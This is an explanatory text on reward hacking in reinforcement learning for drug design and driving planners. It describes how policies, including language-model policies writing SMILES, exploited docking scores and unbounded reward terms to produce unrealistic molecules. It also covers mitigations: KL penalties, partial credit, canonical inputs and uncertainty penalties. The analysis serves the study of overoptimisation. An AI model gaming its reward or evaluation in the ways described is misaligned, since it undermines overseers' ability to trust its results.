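Many drug-design projects also use docking programs, which estimate how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein. A docking score is a proxy with errors that a policy can exploit, though it isn't a learned reward model. Ghugare, Miret and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers*, trained policies against docking scores for five proteins. One type of policy, a fully connected network, earned unusually high rewards by generating long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms.

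To prevent this, the researchers added two measures from chemistry:

reward = (−docking score/20) × drug-likeness × (10 − synthesis difficulty)/9

More negative docking scores mean stronger predicted binding. Drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1, and synthesis difficulty from 1 to 10. A chain with a docking score of −18, a drug-likeness of 0.1 and a synthesis factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.08. A more ordinary molecule with values of −10, 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.28, although the chain would rank higher on docking alone. Because the reward multiplies these terms, a moderately better docking score can't make up for a drug-likeness near zero.

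The new reward seemed to work at first, partly because the runs were too short for the policies to find its weaknesses. The policies had barely improved on their pretrained versions, so Ghugare and colleagues raised the budget tenfold, from 25,000 molecules to 250,000. All the policies then improved considerably, but some exploited the new reward as well, producing unrealistic molecules with docking scores below −20. The formula allows this because the two chemical factors can't exceed 1, while the docking factor has no upper limit. A molecule with a docking score of −25, a drug-likeness of 0.4 and a synthesis factor of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.40, more than the ordinary molecule above.

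The policies that exploited the new reward had learned from 1, 10 or 100 million molecules drawn at random from ZINC, a large database of compounds. The researchers didn't report the same problem for policies pretrained on two curated collections, ChEMBL and a set of 250,000 ZINC molecules. This may mean a better model of known molecules protects better against exploitation, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

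Ghugare and colleagues also found no benefit from a KL penalty when the budget was large. But they judged it by the average reward of the best molecules, using the same reward the policies were trained to raise. A KL penalty that prevented exploitation would look useless or even harmful by that measure, so the finding isn't evidence against using one to limit overoptimisation.

### Rules that flatten the objective

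Each requirement added to a reward makes success rarer. If a molecule meets each of four requirements with probability 0.1, independently, it meets all of them once in 10,000 samples. With a pass-or-fail reward, 99.9 per cent of groups of eight would then contain no success and give no reward gradient. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) reports this problem with the method of Olivecrona and colleagues. The method did well with one requirement, but its success rate and the diversity of its molecules fell sharply when the requirements were activity at two proteins, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis.

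They started each molecule from a promising fragment. An algorithm strips bonds and rings from known active molecules until at most 20 atoms remain, keeping only fragments that the predictor still rates as active. It merges fragments for different properties where they overlap, and a network completes the molecule. With three requirements, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Medicinal chemists also build drugs from fragments, but this method selects fragments using the predictor's ratings. If the predictor overrates a fragment, the error can spread to every molecule built on it.

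A notation that guarantees valid molecules can also make the reward less sensitive to changes in the string. Every string in SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES, decodes to a valid molecule, but Ghugare and colleagues found that policies writing SELFIES generally earned lower rewards than those writing SMILES. Once a SELFIES string contains a token that would break a chemical rule, the decoder ignores the rest, so many different strings produce the same molecule and the same score. Pretrained policies rarely write invalid SMILES anyway, so guaranteed validity gives SELFIES little advantage to offset this.

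Partial credit is another way to make the reward less sparse. *Logos* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to read a description of a molecule, reason about it and write the structure. Each training description comes with the correct molecule. After supervised training, the models were trained using GRPO with eight attempts per description and a KL penalty. An exact match with the correct molecule adds up to 0.2 to the reward, and similarity to it in a standard text notation adds up to another 0.2. Further terms compare chemical fingerprints, which list a molecule's structural features.

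If each of three fingerprint similarities has a weight of 0.1, a wrong answer with 95 per cent similarity on every measure earns 0.475 for its structure, one with 30 per cent earns 0.15, and the correct molecule earns 0.7. If the reward counted only exact matches, both wrong answers would earn zero.

On the ChEBI-20 benchmark, the final 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote valid molecules 99.96 per cent of the time and matched the target exactly 34.1 per cent of the time, up from 9.7 per cent for its first version. Wen and colleagues report that the largest gains came from the reinforcement learning stage. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.9 per cent, and the general-purpose model GPT-5, which did not have the specialised training, reached 24.7 per cent. The researchers did not run GRPO without partial credit, so they can't say how much of the gain came from partial credit.

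Partial credit also assumes that similar structures are nearly as good, but changing a single atom can alter what a molecule does in the body. The exact-match term reduces this risk when the correct answer is known, but in real drug design it usually isn't. In another test, Wen and colleagues asked for molecules with a given solubility and tendency to dissolve in fat. They compared the results with known molecules that had those properties, but did not synthesise or measure the new ones.

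### Symmetry in the reward model's inputs

Rotating a molecule or renumbering its atoms doesn't change its properties. Elton and colleagues explain that it does change the raw atomic coordinates, so a network that receives them has to learn from data that the differences are irrelevant. Inputs based on relative positions, or a network structure that respects the symmetry, remove the need to learn this.

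The text notation has a similar flaw. A molecule with N atoms other than hydrogen generally has at least N different SMILES strings, because the string can start at any of them. If a reward model scores 20 strings for the same molecule, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.19 too high on average, and a policy could learn to write the overrated string. Converting every string to one standard form before scoring prevents this, even far from the training data, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors about the molecule itself.

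The choice of input can also remove information that matters. Standard strings and bond diagrams leave out a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which can determine whether it binds to a protein. A reward model given only these inputs can't distinguish two shapes of the same molecule, however much data it has.

### A driving planner that combines the approaches

*Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines all three kinds of domain knowledge with an uncertainty penalty. Its planner, RITP, proposes a path for the next eight seconds. The policy starts from a network trained to imitate human drivers. The reward model represents the scene by relative distances and angles, so moving or rotating the whole scene doesn't change the score. A separate program then applies traffic rules to the finished plan.

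The reward model learned from recordings to score the human driver's path above alternatives. It scores each predicted situation ten times using Monte Carlo dropout, and the uncertainty estimate is the variance of those scores plus a constant. RITP subtracts 1.5 times this uncertainty from the average score. The constant does not affect comparisons between plans of equal length. This follows the lower-bound argument for penalties, but the researchers did not check whether the penalty was large enough to cover the reward model's errors.

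They also avoided the ordinary policy gradient, which they considered too weak to train such a large network. Instead, they generated up to 230,000 possible paths for a situation, chose the one with the highest predicted long-term reward and trained the policy to imitate it. This gives a strong training signal, but choosing the best of so many paths can favour those whose value the network overestimates.

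Zeng and colleagues tested RITP in simulations based on nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, RITP scored 0.81 out of 1. An imitation-trained network with the same structure scored 0.36, and PLUTO, a leading planner with its own safety rules, scored 0.84. RITP avoided collisions for which it was at fault slightly more often than PLUTO. On separate validation data, the researchers added parts of the method one at a time:

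| Version of the planner | Other vehicles follow recordings | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Started from the imitation-trained network | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Also trained to predict other road users | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Rule-based program added | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The rule-based program brought the largest gain. It compares up to 1,500 paths for safety, legality and progress, then adjusts the chosen one to avoid collisions. Because it runs after training, the policy cannot learn to exploit its flaws. But the benchmark score also measures collisions, traffic violations and progress, so part of the gain may come from optimising nearly the same criteria as the test. The program was also slow, taking 2.6 of the 2.7 seconds needed for each plan, although the researchers expect a faster programming language to help.

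None of these comparisons removed the uncertainty penalty alone, so its contribution to the final score is unknown.
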